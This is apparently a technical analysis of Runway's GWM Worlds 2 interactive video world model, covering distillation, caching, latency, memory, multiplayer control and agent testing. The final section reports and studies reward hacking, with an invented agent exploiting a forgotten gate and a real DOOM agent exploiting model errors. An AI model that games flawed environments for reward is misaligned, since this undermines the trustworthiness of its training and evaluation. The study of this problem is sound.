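On-policy training does not remove every cause of drift. *Trajectory Forcing* cites earlier work in which colours shifted and pictures blurred even after researchers had removed the mismatch between training and use. These experiments also used silent video, while GWM Worlds 2 has to keep speech and sound effects in sync with the picture. Runway has not explained how its distillation treats audio, or whether voices drift as faces do.

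### Lengthening the sequences

Runway found that starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them worked better than keeping one length throughout training. An untrained student makes so many errors over a long sequence that the final frames bear little relation to anything the teacher would produce. The teacher's score for those frames then pushes the student towards an outcome it can't reach from its own earlier frames, which makes the training signal unstable. A student trained on short sequences first has accumulated fewer errors by the later frames, so the teacher's score is useful there. Runway doesn't give the lengths it used or the size of the improvement.

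Huang and colleagues found that their model maintained its quality up to the length it had trained on but declined in much longer videos. NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen*, a 2026 overview, describes a way to extend the range without enormous memory. The student generates a long rollout, but training applies the loss only to a short window that moves along it. This trains the student on context that has degraded over a long rollout, while the gradient covers only a few seconds at a time.

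It is unclear how long the training sequences need to be. *SolarWM*, an open project that also combines teacher forcing with distribution matching, reports that models trained only on five-second sequences ran for minutes to hours. Running time alone doesn't show that five seconds is enough, however, because a model can keep producing frames for an hour while the world in them slowly changes.

### From CausVid to current systems

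Distribution matching distillation began as a method for images. In CausVid, Yin and colleagues extended it to video and used it to turn a bidirectional teacher into a causal student, cutting the denoising steps from 50 to four. In the earlier comparison of these two models, the wait for the first frames fell from 219 seconds to 1.3. CausVid generated 9.4 frames per second, which let viewers watch the video as it formed but was a little short of real time because the clips played at 12 frames per second. The picture was small, at 640 × 352 pixels.

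An experiment by Yin and colleagues explains why recipes like Runway's keep a bidirectional teacher even though the student is causal. A causal teacher accumulates errors, and the student inherited them. The student scored 64.4 for the quality of individual frames and 94.7 for consistency and motion over time with a bidirectional teacher, compared with 61.7 and 91.9 with a causal one. Before distillation, Yin and colleagues also had to train the student on 1,000 examples of the teacher's path from noise to finished video, because distribution matching could be unstable without this step.

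CausVid trained on real frames with noise added, never on its own rollouts. Huang and colleagues identified this as its main flaw, because the gradient was improving videos unlike those the model would produce in use. In their comparison, CausVid's colours became increasingly saturated over the course of a clip. Their on-policy version ran at 17 frames per second on a single H100 graphics processor, just above its video's playback rate of 16, with a delay of 0.69 seconds. Distillation on rollouts took about an hour and a half on 64 processors, whereas CausVid's whole training had taken about two days on the same number.

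Zheng and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, brought the number of steps down further in June 2026. Their recipe, Causal-rCM, uses teacher forcing, consistency distillation on real context, and distribution matching on the student's own output. They tested it on the same small Wan2.1 model at 832 × 480 pixels, generating one latent frame at a time on one H100:

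| Version | VBench score | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original bidirectional model, 50 steps | 82.78 | 0.72 |
| Causal-rCM, 4 steps | 84.29 | 8.3 |
| Causal-rCM, 2 steps | 84.63 | 12.2 |
| Causal-rCM, 1 step | 84.63 | 15.9 |

The two faster versions still use four steps for the opening frame, which has to establish the whole scene. The speeds are more reliable than the scores, because Huang and colleagues gave the same bidirectional model 84.26, about a point and a half more than Zheng and colleagues did, a gap as large as most of the improvements in the table. The scores still suggest that going from four steps to one need not reduce quality much.

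Surprisingly, fewer steps did slightly better. With four steps, the camera tended to rotate slowly to the left across samples, and training became unstable after about 1,000 rounds. With one or two steps, the rotation largely disappeared and training remained stable for about 3,000 rounds. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a single latent frame contains too little to need four steps, and that the extra steps amplify errors fed back from earlier frames. They expect the problem to ease in models where the user controls the movement, because the input then determines where the camera should go. GWM Worlds 2 receives camera input for every frame, so it may be less prone to this rotation. Zheng and colleagues also adapted their recipe to an interactive driving model, but showed only example clips.

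The closest published parallel to Runway's sequence is LingBot-World, an open model that the Robbyant Team (2026) describe in *Advancing Open-source World Models*, from January 2026. Its training has three stages:

1. Pre-training supplies general knowledge of how video looks and moves. The team used an existing model, Wan2.2, with 14 billion parameters per network.
2. Middle-training turns it into a world model that is still bidirectional. The team lengthened the clips from five seconds to 60, then froze the main network and trained small added layers to respond to keys and camera rotation.
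3. Post-training makes the model causal and fast, through distribution matching on the student's own rollouts.

LingBot-World, like Runway's model, gets its controls before it is converted to real time, and its teacher does receive the user's actions when computing its score. LingBot-World's clips are lengthened while the model is still bidirectional, to teach it to keep a place consistent, whereas Runway lengthens its sequences during distillation, to keep the teacher's signal useful.

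The Robbyant Team also added a training step that Runway doesn't mention. In distribution matching, the student learns to match the teacher, so it can pick up the teacher's mistakes. The team therefore trained another network to tell real videos from generated ones, and trained the student to make videos that this network would classify as real, so real footage directly influences the result. They report that this substantially improved picture quality, but give no before-and-after figures.

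The fast version of LingBot-World runs at 16 frames per second at 480p on one multi-processor server, with a delay of under a second. In a test with 100 videos, each longer than 30 seconds, LingBot-World scored 0.89 on VBench's measure of how much movement a video contains, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two other open world models, Yume-1.5 and HY-World 1.5. It flickered slightly more than HY-World 1.5. The team doesn't say whether it tested the fast version or the slower model it was converted from, so the scores don't show how much quality was lost in the conversion. The team describes the visible loss as marginal, but also reports that scenes gradually lose their original structure as a session goes on.

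GWM Worlds 2 generates video at 720p, a higher resolution than CausVid, the Wan2.1 models in the Causal-rCM tests or the fast version of LingBot-World as tested. The Robbyant Team also lists HY-World 1.5 as a real-time model at 720p. Resolution and frame rate do not show which training method is better, because a company can also gain speed by using more processors. NVIDIA warns against comparing speeds across papers because model size, hardware, resolution and the number of steps all differ. Runway has disclosed only the resolution and frame rate for GWM Worlds 2, and says real-time generation still gives up some fidelity for speed.

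## Generating each frame in time and remembering earlier ones

GWM Worlds 2 repeats one generation step throughout a session. According to Runway, the model receives at each step a global context (the genesis prompt and first frame), the current camera input and text actions, and a cache of recent frames.

In the street-sweeper scene, the step at five seconds would go roughly like this:

1. The program converts the two current actions, the sweeper's line and his pointing arm, into tokens, the units of data that the network processes. It does the same with the camera input, and adds random noise in place of the new picture and sound.
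2. Over a few passes, the network removes the noise from the video and audio latents together, so the sweeper's lips can match his words.
3. The video and audio decoders turn the finished latents into pixels and sound.
4. The new frame enters the cache. If the cache is full, the oldest frame drops out.

Both decoders are causal, like the network, and each keeps its own cache. Without it, a decoder would have to reprocess earlier latents at every step to make the new frame follow smoothly from the last one.

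### What each token attends to

The network combines all this information through attention, an operation in which each token draws on the content of others. The network computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of values:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. A key that matches the query better gets a larger weight. If token i could attend to only two tokens, with scores q · k / √d of 2 and 0, their weights would be 88% and 12%.

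Both sums run only over the tokens that token i may attend to. Runway's attention pattern sets the limits:

| Token | Attends to | Does not attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Global (genesis prompt and first frame) | Global tokens | Any generated frame, text action or camera input |
| Video, audio or text token in a frame | Global tokens, its own frame, and earlier frames in the window | Later frames, and frames that have left the window |

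Each frame also has camera tokens. Runway says every token attends to the global tokens, but doesn't specify whether camera tokens also attend to earlier frames.

Global tokens attend only to each other, so their keys and values never change and the program can compute them once at the start. The drawback is that nothing in the session can update them. If the first frame shows a closed door, the keys and values for that door stay the same after someone opens it.

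The keys and values of past frames do not change either, so the model can store them in a KV cache and compute new ones only for the current frame at each step. Runway's diagram shows the text tokens of past frames in the cache along with their picture and sound, so the wording of an action can still influence the model for a while after the action ends.

Runway has not published how it updates the cache, but *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a similar model. After the last denoising pass, that model's network runs once more on the clean frame to compute the keys and values it will store. With four denoising passes, each latent frame takes five passes in total.

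### The time budget

At 24 frames per second, the system has 41.7 milliseconds to generate each frame. In that time it also has to produce 2,000 audio samples, since the audio runs at 48,000 samples per second. A system that took two milliseconds too long on every frame would be almost three seconds behind after a minute.

Runway's *Building Runway Characters* (2026) describes how the company met this budget for its talking-character model. Each step of that model produces four video frames and must finish within 167 milliseconds. The diffusion network takes 151 milliseconds and the decoder 119, so running one after the other would take 270 milliseconds, or about 15 frames per second. Runway put the decoder on a separate processor, where it decodes one group of frames while the network generates the next. The pace then depends only on the slower part, the network, and its 151 milliseconds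 for four frames gives the 37 milliseconds per frame that Runway reports.

Runway calls both this model and GWM Worlds 2 "frame-by-frame", even though this model makes four frames per step. If GWM Worlds 2 does the same, each step would have 167 milliseconds to make four frames and 8,000 audio samples, and a new text action could take effect only six times a second. GWM Worlds 2 could still take camera input for every frame, because one step could use four frames' worth of camera movement.

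### Throughput and latency

Running the two parts at once raises throughput, the number of frames per second, but does not shorten latency, the delay between an input and its first effect. In Runway Characters, each group of frames still takes 151 milliseconds in the network and 119 in the decoder. An input that arrives just after a step has begun must also wait for the next step. These delays alone total between 270 and about 440 milliseconds, and Runway measured 567 for the whole video pipeline.

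In an extreme case, a system could buffer a full second of finished video before showing it. The video would play at a steady 24 frames per second, but every key press would take effect a second late.

The Wan Team makes the same distinction in *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026), which describes the first version of its conversational model. To keep up, the part that generates latents has to finish each 160-millisecond unit and exchange data with the rest of the system within 160 milliseconds. The response takes longer, about 200 milliseconds, because the system also has to encode the user's input, update the model's state and decode the result. Version 0.3 has the same latency, according to *Video = World + Event Stream*.

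| System | Task | Video | Pace | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Characters | Animating a talking character from one image | 720p in Runway's clips, 24 frames per second | 37 ms per frame | 1.75 s on the server, plus about 0.4 s for the network |
| Wan-Streamer v0.3 | Conversing by text, voice and video | 640 × 368, 25 frames per second | 4 frames per 160 ms | About 200 ms in the model, 550 ms with the network |
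| GWM Worlds 2 | Generating a world that users can steer | 720p, 24 frames per second | At most 41.7 ms per frame on average | Not disclosed |

The 37 milliseconds for Runway Characters measures throughput, so it can't be compared with Wan-Streamer's 200. The two systems' latencies aren't directly comparable either. Of the 1.75 seconds for Runway Characters, 1.185 seconds go to a separate voice agent that must finish before the character can reply. Wan-Streamer does that work inside the model, but its frames have only about a quarter as many pixels as 720p. Its latency is also measured from when a full 160-millisecond unit of the user's input is available, which leaves out the time spent collecting it.

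A key press in GWM Worlds 2 needs no voice agent, so the 567 milliseconds of the Characters video pipeline is a better guide to its delay than the full 1.75 seconds. The comparison is still rough, because GWM Worlds 2 also generates sound and may have to redraw the whole scene when the camera turns. Runway says only that in real-time use actions "immediately affect the generation stream". Alaluf and colleagues estimate that a system stops feeling interactive at around half a second of delay. Wan-Streamer's total delay is slightly longer than that, and so is the delay of the Characters video pipeline, even without network delay.

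### What a sliding window forgets

The time budget also limits how much video the model can keep in its cache, because each new token has to be compared with every key there. Runway hasn't published its compression ratio, so this rough estimate uses Wan2.1's. *Wonder* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wan2.1's compressor shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4. If the network then groups the latents into blocks of two by two, a 720p latent frame has 3,600 video tokens. Five seconds of video has 108,000 tokens and a minute has about 1.3 million, so keeping a minute in the cache would take about twelve times as many comparisons per frame as keeping five seconds.

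Runway's general recipe keeps every latent to preserve quality, which is practical for a short clip. GWM Worlds 2 keeps only a sliding window of recent frames, presumably because a session can go on indefinitely. Runway does not disclose the length of the window, but it admits that the model's long-term memory is imperfect.

Suppose that the window is five seconds long, or 120 frames, and that the first frame shows a hallway with a closed door:

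| Time | Event | Images of the door available to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The session starts | Closed, in the first frame |
| 0:10–0:12 | A woman opens the door | Closed in the first frame, opening in recent frames |
| 0:15 | She turns a corner and the door goes out of view | Closed in the first frame, open in recent frames |
| 0:20 | The last frame showing the open door leaves the window | Closed, in the first frame |
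| 1:15 | She comes back around the corner | Closed, in the first frame |

If she had looked back at 0:18, the window would still have held two seconds of video showing the open door. At 1:15, the only image of the door is more than a minute out of date. The model may well draw the door with the right colour and handle, but shut.

An evicted frame can leave a trace. The network computed the keys and values of the next few frames while that frame was still in the window, so they may carry some of its content forward. Measurements on another model suggest that this doesn't preserve much. Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTrace*, tested Matrix-Game-2, an open world model with 1.3 billion parameters, by moving away from a place and returning to it. They scored the similarity of the two views, with higher scores for closer matches. Their table compares an ordinary sliding window with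 WorldTrace, their own method of managing the cache:

| Chunks of video generated | Sliding window | WorldTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.805 | 0.891 |
| 16 | 0.577 | 0.798 |
| 32 | 0.422 | 0.750 |
| 128 | 0.251 | 0.698 |

The window in this test was only six latent frames, so the scores don't indicate how quickly GWM Worlds 2 would lose a place.

Wu and colleagues also found that storing more frames is not enough. The model encodes each frame's place in time by rotating the frame's keys through an angle that depends on the frame number. When a stored frame is much older than any in the training clips, the difference in angle is one that did not occur in training, and attention no longer retrieves the frame reliably. WorldTrace gives old frames substitute positions within the training range. It needs no retraining but uses 3.1 GB more memory and takes 27% more time.

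What the cache keeps from an old frame also matters. Averaged across the tests, the sliding window scored 0.587. Summaries made by averaging old frames did no better, at 0.576, but keeping a single old frame intact raised the score to 0.715. WorldTrace, the full method, uses both and scored 0.778. When the camera turned a full circle, WorldTrace made almost no difference: the score was 0.423 with it and 0.406 without.

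### Ways to keep more of the past

Other researchers have changed the model itself. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a real-time model that stores each frame with the camera's position and direction. To generate a new view, the system retrieves frames from nearby positions and uses them as context. The context can stay small however long the session lasts, though the number of stored frames keeps growing. Position alone would not be enough for the hallway door, because the system would have stored views from almost the same spot with the door closed and with it open. World Labs leaves modeling worlds that change to future work.

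Mo and colleagues' model, WorldWeaver, keeps a sliding window but adds "world state registers", a fixed set of tokens that the network rewrites after each latent frame:

r_i = G(r_(i−1), x_(i−W+1), …, x_i, a_i)

r_i is the content of the registers after frame i, G is the network, W is the length of the window, the x terms are the frames in it, and a_i is the players' actions. The next frame depends on r_i as well as on the window. Because each version of the registers builds on the one before, the fact that a door is open could survive after every frame showing it has gone. This is the closest of these designs to a game engine's record of the door.

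The difficulty is getting the network to store the right facts. Mo and colleagues trained WorldWeaver on about 126 hours of two-player *Minecraft* and had it use the registers to predict each player's position and movement, an overhead view of the scene, and a written description of it. The game supplies the positions and the overhead view, but, as they acknowledge, real-world video does not come with such labels. The registers can also drift, just as frames do.

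*WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) builds a memory that reflects the three-dimensional layout of a scene, without building an explicit 3D model or estimating depth. The system picks up to nine earlier latent frames that together cover as much as possible of what the camera is about to see. An encoder adapted from a network for generating new views of a scene combines those frames and their camera positions into one representation. The system then queries this representation with the upcoming camera positions and passes a fixed number of tokens to the video model.

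Wonder, the model from Xu and colleagues, keeps the keys and values of every past frame but attends to only a few of them. It groups frames into chunks of two latent frames and stores a short summary of each chunk's keys. At each step, it attends in full detail to the first chunk, the two most recent ones, and a fixed number of others whose summaries best match the current query.

| Remedy | Cost while running | Result when returning to a place |
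|---|---|---|
| Frames retrieved by position (World Labs) | Runs on one H100 processor; storage grows | No measurement published |
| State registers (Mo and colleagues) | A fixed set of extra tokens, updated every step | 43.8% of memory checks passed without registers, 62.5% with registers alone, 46.9% in the full model |
| 3D-aware memory (Yu and colleagues) | 0.062 s per nine latent frames; 16 frames per second on four processors | Visual difference of 0.186 for the fast version and 0.255 for the slower one, against 0.487 for the best competing model |
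| Selected parts of the full history (Xu and colleagues) | Constant attention cost, but storage grows; 16 frames per second on several processors | Example images only |

WorldCrafter has the strongest evidence. Yu and colleagues tested it on 725 videos of 528 to 1,648 frames each. When they replaced its memory with four retrieved latent frames, the visual difference rose from 0.255 to 0.497. Retrieving some old frames did no better than the competing model, so the gain seems to come from how the system combines them. The memory is also faster than methods that estimate depth and warp old frames into the new view, which took 1.346 seconds for the same nine latent frames.

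However, WorldCrafter generates video in chunks of nine latent frames and needs the camera's path for the whole chunk in advance. If its compressor shrinks time by a factor of four, each chunk is about two seconds of video at 16 frames per second. A user who changed direction just after a chunk began would have to wait for the next one. A design like this would improve GWM Worlds 2's memory but slow its responses, unless it also used much shorter chunks.

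The WorldWeaver results are harder to interpret. Registers alone raised the memory score by almost 19 points, but most of that gain disappeared in the full model, which did best overall. The test may also have only 32 cases, since all the memory scores that Mo and colleagues report are close to multiples of 1/32. If so, the full model's improvement over the baseline, from 43.8% to 46.9%, comes from a single case. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of training video, the same score ranged from 21.9% to 84.3%.

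Wonder's method looks easiest to add to GWM Worlds 2, which already attends to its first and most recent frames and would need only the matching chunks from the middle. It would still require more training, because Xu and colleagues found distillation unstable when they introduced this kind of selective attention directly. They first had to train the model with random parts of its history hidden. They also had to renumber old frames to keep them within the trained range, much as WorldTrace does. They scored only picture quality and camera accuracy, so the only evidence that the method improves memory is the images they chose to show.

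Even a good score in these tests would not show whether the hallway door stays as the woman left it. WorldTrace and WorldCrafter compare the view on return with the view on the first visit, so a place scores higher if it has stayed the same. If the woman opened the door between the two views, a model that correctly drew it open would score worse than one that drew it shut. Mo and colleagues come closer to testing for this with a set of tests on building, in which players change the world themselves. WorldWeaver passed 28.1% of those, compared with 9.4% for the baseline.

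## Running a session with one or more people

GWM Worlds 2 needs text actions throughout a session. Runway describes three ways to provide them, which differ in when someone writes the actions and whether generation waits for them.

| Mode | Who writes the actions | Tolerable delay | Suited to | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of time | The user, perhaps with a language model, before generation starts | Minutes or more | Film, advertising | The script carries on after the picture has departed from it |
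| Turn-based | The user chooses at each decision point, and a language model can turn the choice into timed actions | A few seconds | Visual novels, interactive film | The user can't act between decision points |
| Real-time | The user, while generation continues | A fraction of a second | Games, interactive experiences | Actions arrive late or describe too little |

Runway gives no figures for delay and doesn't discuss most of these failures, so both columns are inferences from how each mode works.

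Suppose a script has a cook lift a pan at five seconds and pour from it at eight. If the model leaves the pan on the stove, the pouring action still arrives at eight seconds, and a second pan may appear in the cook's hand. A filmmaker can edit the script and run it again.

In turn-based use, generation stops at each decision. Runway doesn't specify what the viewer sees during the pause. A frozen picture wouldn't push anything out of the model's memory, since old frames leave the sliding window only when new ones arrive, but it would look odd in the middle of a splash. Writers would do better to place decisions at quiet moments, such as just after a character asks a question.

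Runway considers real-time use the hardest case, because the text has to be ready almost immediately. Even vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can't respond within tens of milliseconds. If such a model needed one second to process the screen image and write an action, the action would be based on an image 24 frames old.

### Playing with keys and a mouse

Runway's demo avoids the wait by assigning prepared prompts to keys and mouse buttons. The W key might send "The character moves forward", and a left-click might send "The character throws a ball". Mouse movement steers the camera and needs no text. In one clip, a player uses these controls to play a mage in a snowy pass, and a timeline below the picture shows each action.

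WorldPrompt gives every action a start time and an end time, but a key press supplies only the start. For walking, the software could keep sending the sentence until the player releases the key. A throw is harder because it lasts longer than the click that starts it. *WorldMind* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution in a system for generated boss fights. The system looks up a fixed duration for each of the boss's moves and repeats the phrase in every time slot until the move is over. Runway hasn't explained how its demo sets the end of an action.

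Most of the clips in Runway's section on real-time generation come from the demo. The model generated all the clips live, but Runway wrote the actions for some of them beforehand. Runway doesn't label which ones, so a richly detailed clip is weak evidence of what a player could get by pressing keys.

### Turning around

Runway finds that actions written ahead of time currently give better quality because they can describe much more of the scene. It gives the example of a player turning around. As an invented illustration, a mage faces up a pass, and at ten seconds the camera turns 180 degrees over two seconds to show ground not yet seen on screen.

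An author who has planned the turn can add an action that is addressed to the scene and runs from second 10 to second 12: "Behind the mage, a stone bridge crosses a frozen stream, with a burned watchtower on the far bank." That text guides all 48 frames of the turn as the new area comes into view.

In the demo, the mouse controls rotation, and the only text action might be "The character moves forward". The model's only other inputs are the genesis prompt, the first frame and recent frames. If these depict only a snowy pass, the model will probably generate more snow and rock. The result may look convincing but lack a bridge that the story needs.

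The gap can widen if the player looks away long enough for the view to leave the sliding window. The author can send the description again and get back a bridge and a tower, but the stones may differ. In the demo, nobody has written down the details the model invented, so they can't be restored from text.

Someone building a real-time world could instead describe the bridge in the genesis prompt, but then it might appear in front of the mage before the turn. Runway has published no measured comparison of the two methods. It also reports that very quick rotations can degrade details, textures and geometry.

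### A conversation that needs a harness

A harness that tracked where the camera was pointing could write descriptions during play, like the one of the bridge. Runway's own example of using a harness is dialogue with a non-player character (NPC), a character that no player controls. In most games, writers script these conversations in advance as branching trees of recorded lines.

The deckhand on the invented ferry can serve as the NPC. Three seconds into the session, he said "Ten minutes to the landing". At 4:03, the passenger asks aloud, "How much longer?" A harness might handle the question like this:

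1. It detects that the passenger has stopped speaking and transcribes the words, since Runway lists no microphone input for the model.
2. It looks up the state of the world. Its record shows that the deckhand promised ten minutes, four minutes ago. That moment may have left the cache long before.
3. It sends the question and the state to a language model, which writes the reply "Six minutes, if the wind holds."
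4. It turns the reply into timed actions. The deckhand faces the passenger from 4:05 to 4:06 and says the line from 4:05 to 4:08. The harness has to estimate how long the line takes to say.
5. It records the answer, so that the deckhand doesn't contradict himself a minute later.

GWM Worlds 2 then generates the voice and the lip movements. The video keeps running during the first four steps, so the harness also needs an action it can send immediately, such as "the deckhand looks up from the rope and listens".

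Runway Characters gives an idea of the delay. In live tests, Agarwal and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.13 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the character's reply, and the voice agent alone took 1.42 seconds. People in conversation leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds on average. A harness for GWM Worlds 2 might save some time because it needs only text from the language model, not speech. But it needs the full line before it can start a speech action, while Runway Characters can start animating when the agent's first audio arrives.

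Interruptions also take effect after a delay. When users of Runway Characters talked over the character, it kept speaking for a median of 0.78 seconds after the agent signalled the interruption, because three to five short chunks of speech were already in the pipeline. If GWM Worlds 2 also works several steps ahead, the deckhand would say a few more words after the harness cancelled his line.

The harness's record can also be wrong. The harness may request that the deckhand coil the rope and log it as done while the rope still lies loose in the picture. WorldMind partly addresses this by reading the picture as well as keeping a log of the boss's moves. A small network estimates the distance and angle between the fighters from three recent frames. A language model chooses the next move, and a program removes any that the boss can't use yet.

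Deng and colleagues report that in their main test game the distance was off by an average of 2.9% of the typical fighting distance, and the angle by about 13 degrees. Two language models judging the results preferred WorldMind in about 70% of comparisons with systems that left the boss's behaviour to the video model or set it from outside. The test fights had only one decision every five seconds. The network was trained on games whose engines supplied the true distances, and it needed further training to read the state of a new game. Users of GWM Worlds 2 can invent a world in a sentence, and no engine can supply the true distances for it.

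### How Solaris divides the work

Runway has described a full system of this kind in Solaris, its interface generator. Runway's Solaris is unrelated to the Minecraft world model in *Solaris: Building a Multiplayer Video World Model in Minecraft* (2026).

In Runway's Solaris, the user clicks and drags on a generated picture. Alaluf and colleagues explain that a language model keeps the state of the session and determines what each action means, and a visual model generates the result. The language model also decides whether an action changes the current scene or leads to a new one, and it writes the visual model's prompts. On an X-ray of a hand, for example, the same drag can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) describes a user clicking on a cat, after which clicking applies the cat's fur to whatever the user touches. The picture may not show that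 clicking now has a different effect, so the system has to store that fact elsewhere.

This design can keep the slow language model out of the fast loop. If the prompt already specifies that a drag measures the hand, the visual model should be able to respond to the drag without waiting for new text. A harness for GWM Worlds 2 could work similarly by rewriting the sentences attached to the keys as the story progresses. When the mage reaches a castle, the E key might change from "picks up a stone" to "lowers the drawbridge". The harness would still have to convert each key press into text because GWM Worlds 2, unlike Solaris, doesn't accept clicks and drags directly.

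Alaluf and colleagues give no timings for the language model. Their user study compared Solaris as a whole with coded interfaces, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work. They also list coherence over long, open-ended sessions as unsolved, even with a language model holding the state.

### Continuing from a video

A session can also start from an existing video instead of a single image. In Runway's example, the model receives an eight-second video and a player then takes over, running, firing a rifle and diving to the ground. Runway calls this prefilling, which suggests that the system encodes the video and loads it into the cache as if the model had just generated it.

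An eight-second video contains 192 frames and 384,000 audio samples, so it can convey things a still image can't, such as the speed of a movement or the sound of a voice. The benefit may not last, because these frames leave the sliding window like any others. Runway doesn't specify whether the video's opening frame also becomes the permanent first frame. If it doesn't, the model could lose a face that appears only in the video once those frames have left the window.

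Runway says the environment and audio stay consistent with the input video. The evidence is a single example. Its input was a generated video, so the example doesn't show how the model would continue real camera footage. The timeline for the live part also lists "machine gun chatter" and "mortar explosion" as actions. Because some of the battle noise came from these new prompts, the match in sound doesn't show how much the model carried over from the video.

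### Sharing a world

Several people can join the same session. In Runway's demo, each person can select a different role, such as player 1, player 2 or director, and each role has its own actions addressed to its own subjects. The demo uses LiveKit, a system for live audio and video, to broadcast the same picture and sound to everyone. An AI agent can control subjects in place of a person.

With one broadcast, all players share one camera. In a first-person world, player 2 would see through player 1's eyes. In third person, a player whose character leaves the frame can't see the character they are controlling. Runway does not say who controls the camera when several players join.

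If each person has a different role, two people can't send opposite instructions to one character. Runway doesn't say whether the demo stops two people from taking the same role. People in different roles can still send conflicting actions that involve the same object. Suppose player 1 sends "lights a torch at the campfire" just as the director sends "the campfire goes out". The model receives both actions for the same frames. It might show the torch catching just before the fire dies, show a torch lit from cold ashes, or leave out one of the actions. Runway describes no rule for which action takes priority and shows no test of such a case. In its desert survivor clip, the player's and director's actions are compatible.

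Other researchers have made control more explicit. In *ReactiveGWM* (2026), users start by marking each character as either externally controlled or an NPC with a rule for reacting. The *Elden Ring* model from Zhu and colleagues, which uses a separate phrase for each fighter, could control three fighters at once after training only on scenes with two. Both designs specify who controls whom, but the video model still determines what happens when two characters reach for the same object.

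*MASS* (2026) moves that decision out of the video model. One learned network combines all the players' actions and updates a single shared state, and another uses that state to draw each player's view. In such a system, the torch would be lit or unlit before anything appeared on screen. The researchers ran it for 10,000 steps with 1,024 players, but in the game Snake, whose state is far simpler than a desert camp's.

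In tests so far, most generated worlds have failed to handle direct conflicts between players. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where two Minecraft players place different blocks in the same spot at the same moment. A system passed if both players' views showed the same plausible result, whichever block won. Solaris, a multiplayer Minecraft model, passed 5 of 30 cases, and Gamma-World, another multiplayer model, passed one. Recordings from the real game passed 25, so the test may reject some correct results.

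These models generate a separate view for each player, and the views can disagree. In GWM Worlds 2 everyone watches the same broadcast, so this can't happen, but the model still has to produce one sensible outcome when actions conflict. A harness could settle some conflicts before they reach the model. If the director's action arrived first, the harness could replace player 1's action with "holds the torch to the cold ashes". This first-come rule adds almost no delay, but it favours whoever has the faster connection and requires the harness to detect that lighting the torch depends on the fire.

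## Letting AI agents act in the generated world

An AI agent can choose the text actions in GWM Worlds 2 in place of a human player. The agent is a separate program that receives an instruction and the latest frame, then chooses an action such as "moves forward". GWM Worlds 2 generates frames that show the result, and the agent uses them to choose its next action.

Runway doesn't name the model behind its agent, or say how often the agent acts or in what form it receives the picture. Because generation continues while the agent decides, a robot walking at one metre per second could overshoot its target by a metre if the agent took a second to respond. Pausing generation for each decision would avoid this, but the test would no longer show how well the agent copes in real time.

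In one of Runway's clips, a single agent controls both an adventurer and the surrounding castle. The timeline lists 17 actions for the adventurer, including parries, sword cuts and a leap, and four for the castle: a gust of wind, torches going out, and masonry crumbling twice. In another clip, an agent rides a jet ski. Runway gives no goal for either session, so the clips show that an agent can send actions and get a response, but not how well it plays.

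### The flag test

Runway also gave the agent a goal, in what it calls a simple test scenario. The world held two flags, red on the left and blue on the right, and a humanoid robot with four actions: forward, backward, left and right. Runway reports that the agent succeeded on its first try both when told to go to the red flag and when told to go to the blue one. Runway then told the agent to go to the red flag and then the blue one, and reports that it succeeded again.

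Three successes are too few to estimate how reliable the agent is. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time would pass all three independent attempts about once in 20. Runway also reports no baseline, and an agent that walked to a random flag would pass each single-flag case half the time.

The agent may not have needed the picture, because the published timeline contains only two actions, "strafes left" and "moves forward", and an agent could choose both after reading that the red flag is on the left. Runway could have checked this by swapping the flags without telling the agent, or by changing the scene, but it describes only one layout. It also doesn't say who or what decided that the robot had reached a flag.

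### What training and evaluation require

Runway concludes from these demonstrations that GWM Worlds 2 can serve as a simulated environment for evaluating agents and for training them in diverse settings. The flag test shows that the loop works. Training an agent by trial and error takes many more attempts, and it makes demands that a game engine meets more easily:

| Requirement | Game engine | GWM Worlds 2 |
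|---|---|---|
| Actions have the right consequences | Programmers write the rules | The model learned them from video, and Runway reports no error rate |
| The state of the world is stable | Memory holds an entry for each object | The model relies on recent frames, the genesis prompt and the first frame |
| The reward is reliable | A program calculates it from the state | A person or another AI model has to judge the picture |
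| Attempts can start identically | A saved game restores the state | The prompt and image can be the same, but the random noise may differ |

The noise matters when an evaluator compares two agents. Both may start from the same picture, but the model could generate a clear path behind the robot for one agent and a ditch for the other. Runway doesn't say whether users can hold the noise constant across runs.

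An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from unstable state. Suppose the first frame shows an open gate, and a guard shuts it two seconds later. The agent earns a reward for reaching the courtyard beyond, which should now require finding a key. In one attempt, its character happens to face a wall long enough for the frames of the gate closing to leave the sliding window. When the character turns back, the model draws the gate open, as in the first frame, and the character walks through to the reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the agent learns to face a wall until the gate opens, which wouldn't work in a real building.

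*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2018, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of *DOOM*. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming or put them out as they formed. The real game has no such move. This agent had access to the network's internal state, which made the imitation's errors easier to find. An agent in GWM Worlds 2 would probably have only the picture and sound, but it could still come across errors by chance, as with the gate.

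*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let V(π) be the average score the policy earns in the true environment, and V̂(π) its average score in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

V̂(π₁) > V̂(π₂) but V(π₁) < V(π₂)

In the gate example, π₁ faces the wall and π₂ looks for the key. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also uses a looser definition of exploitation to derive a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid it.

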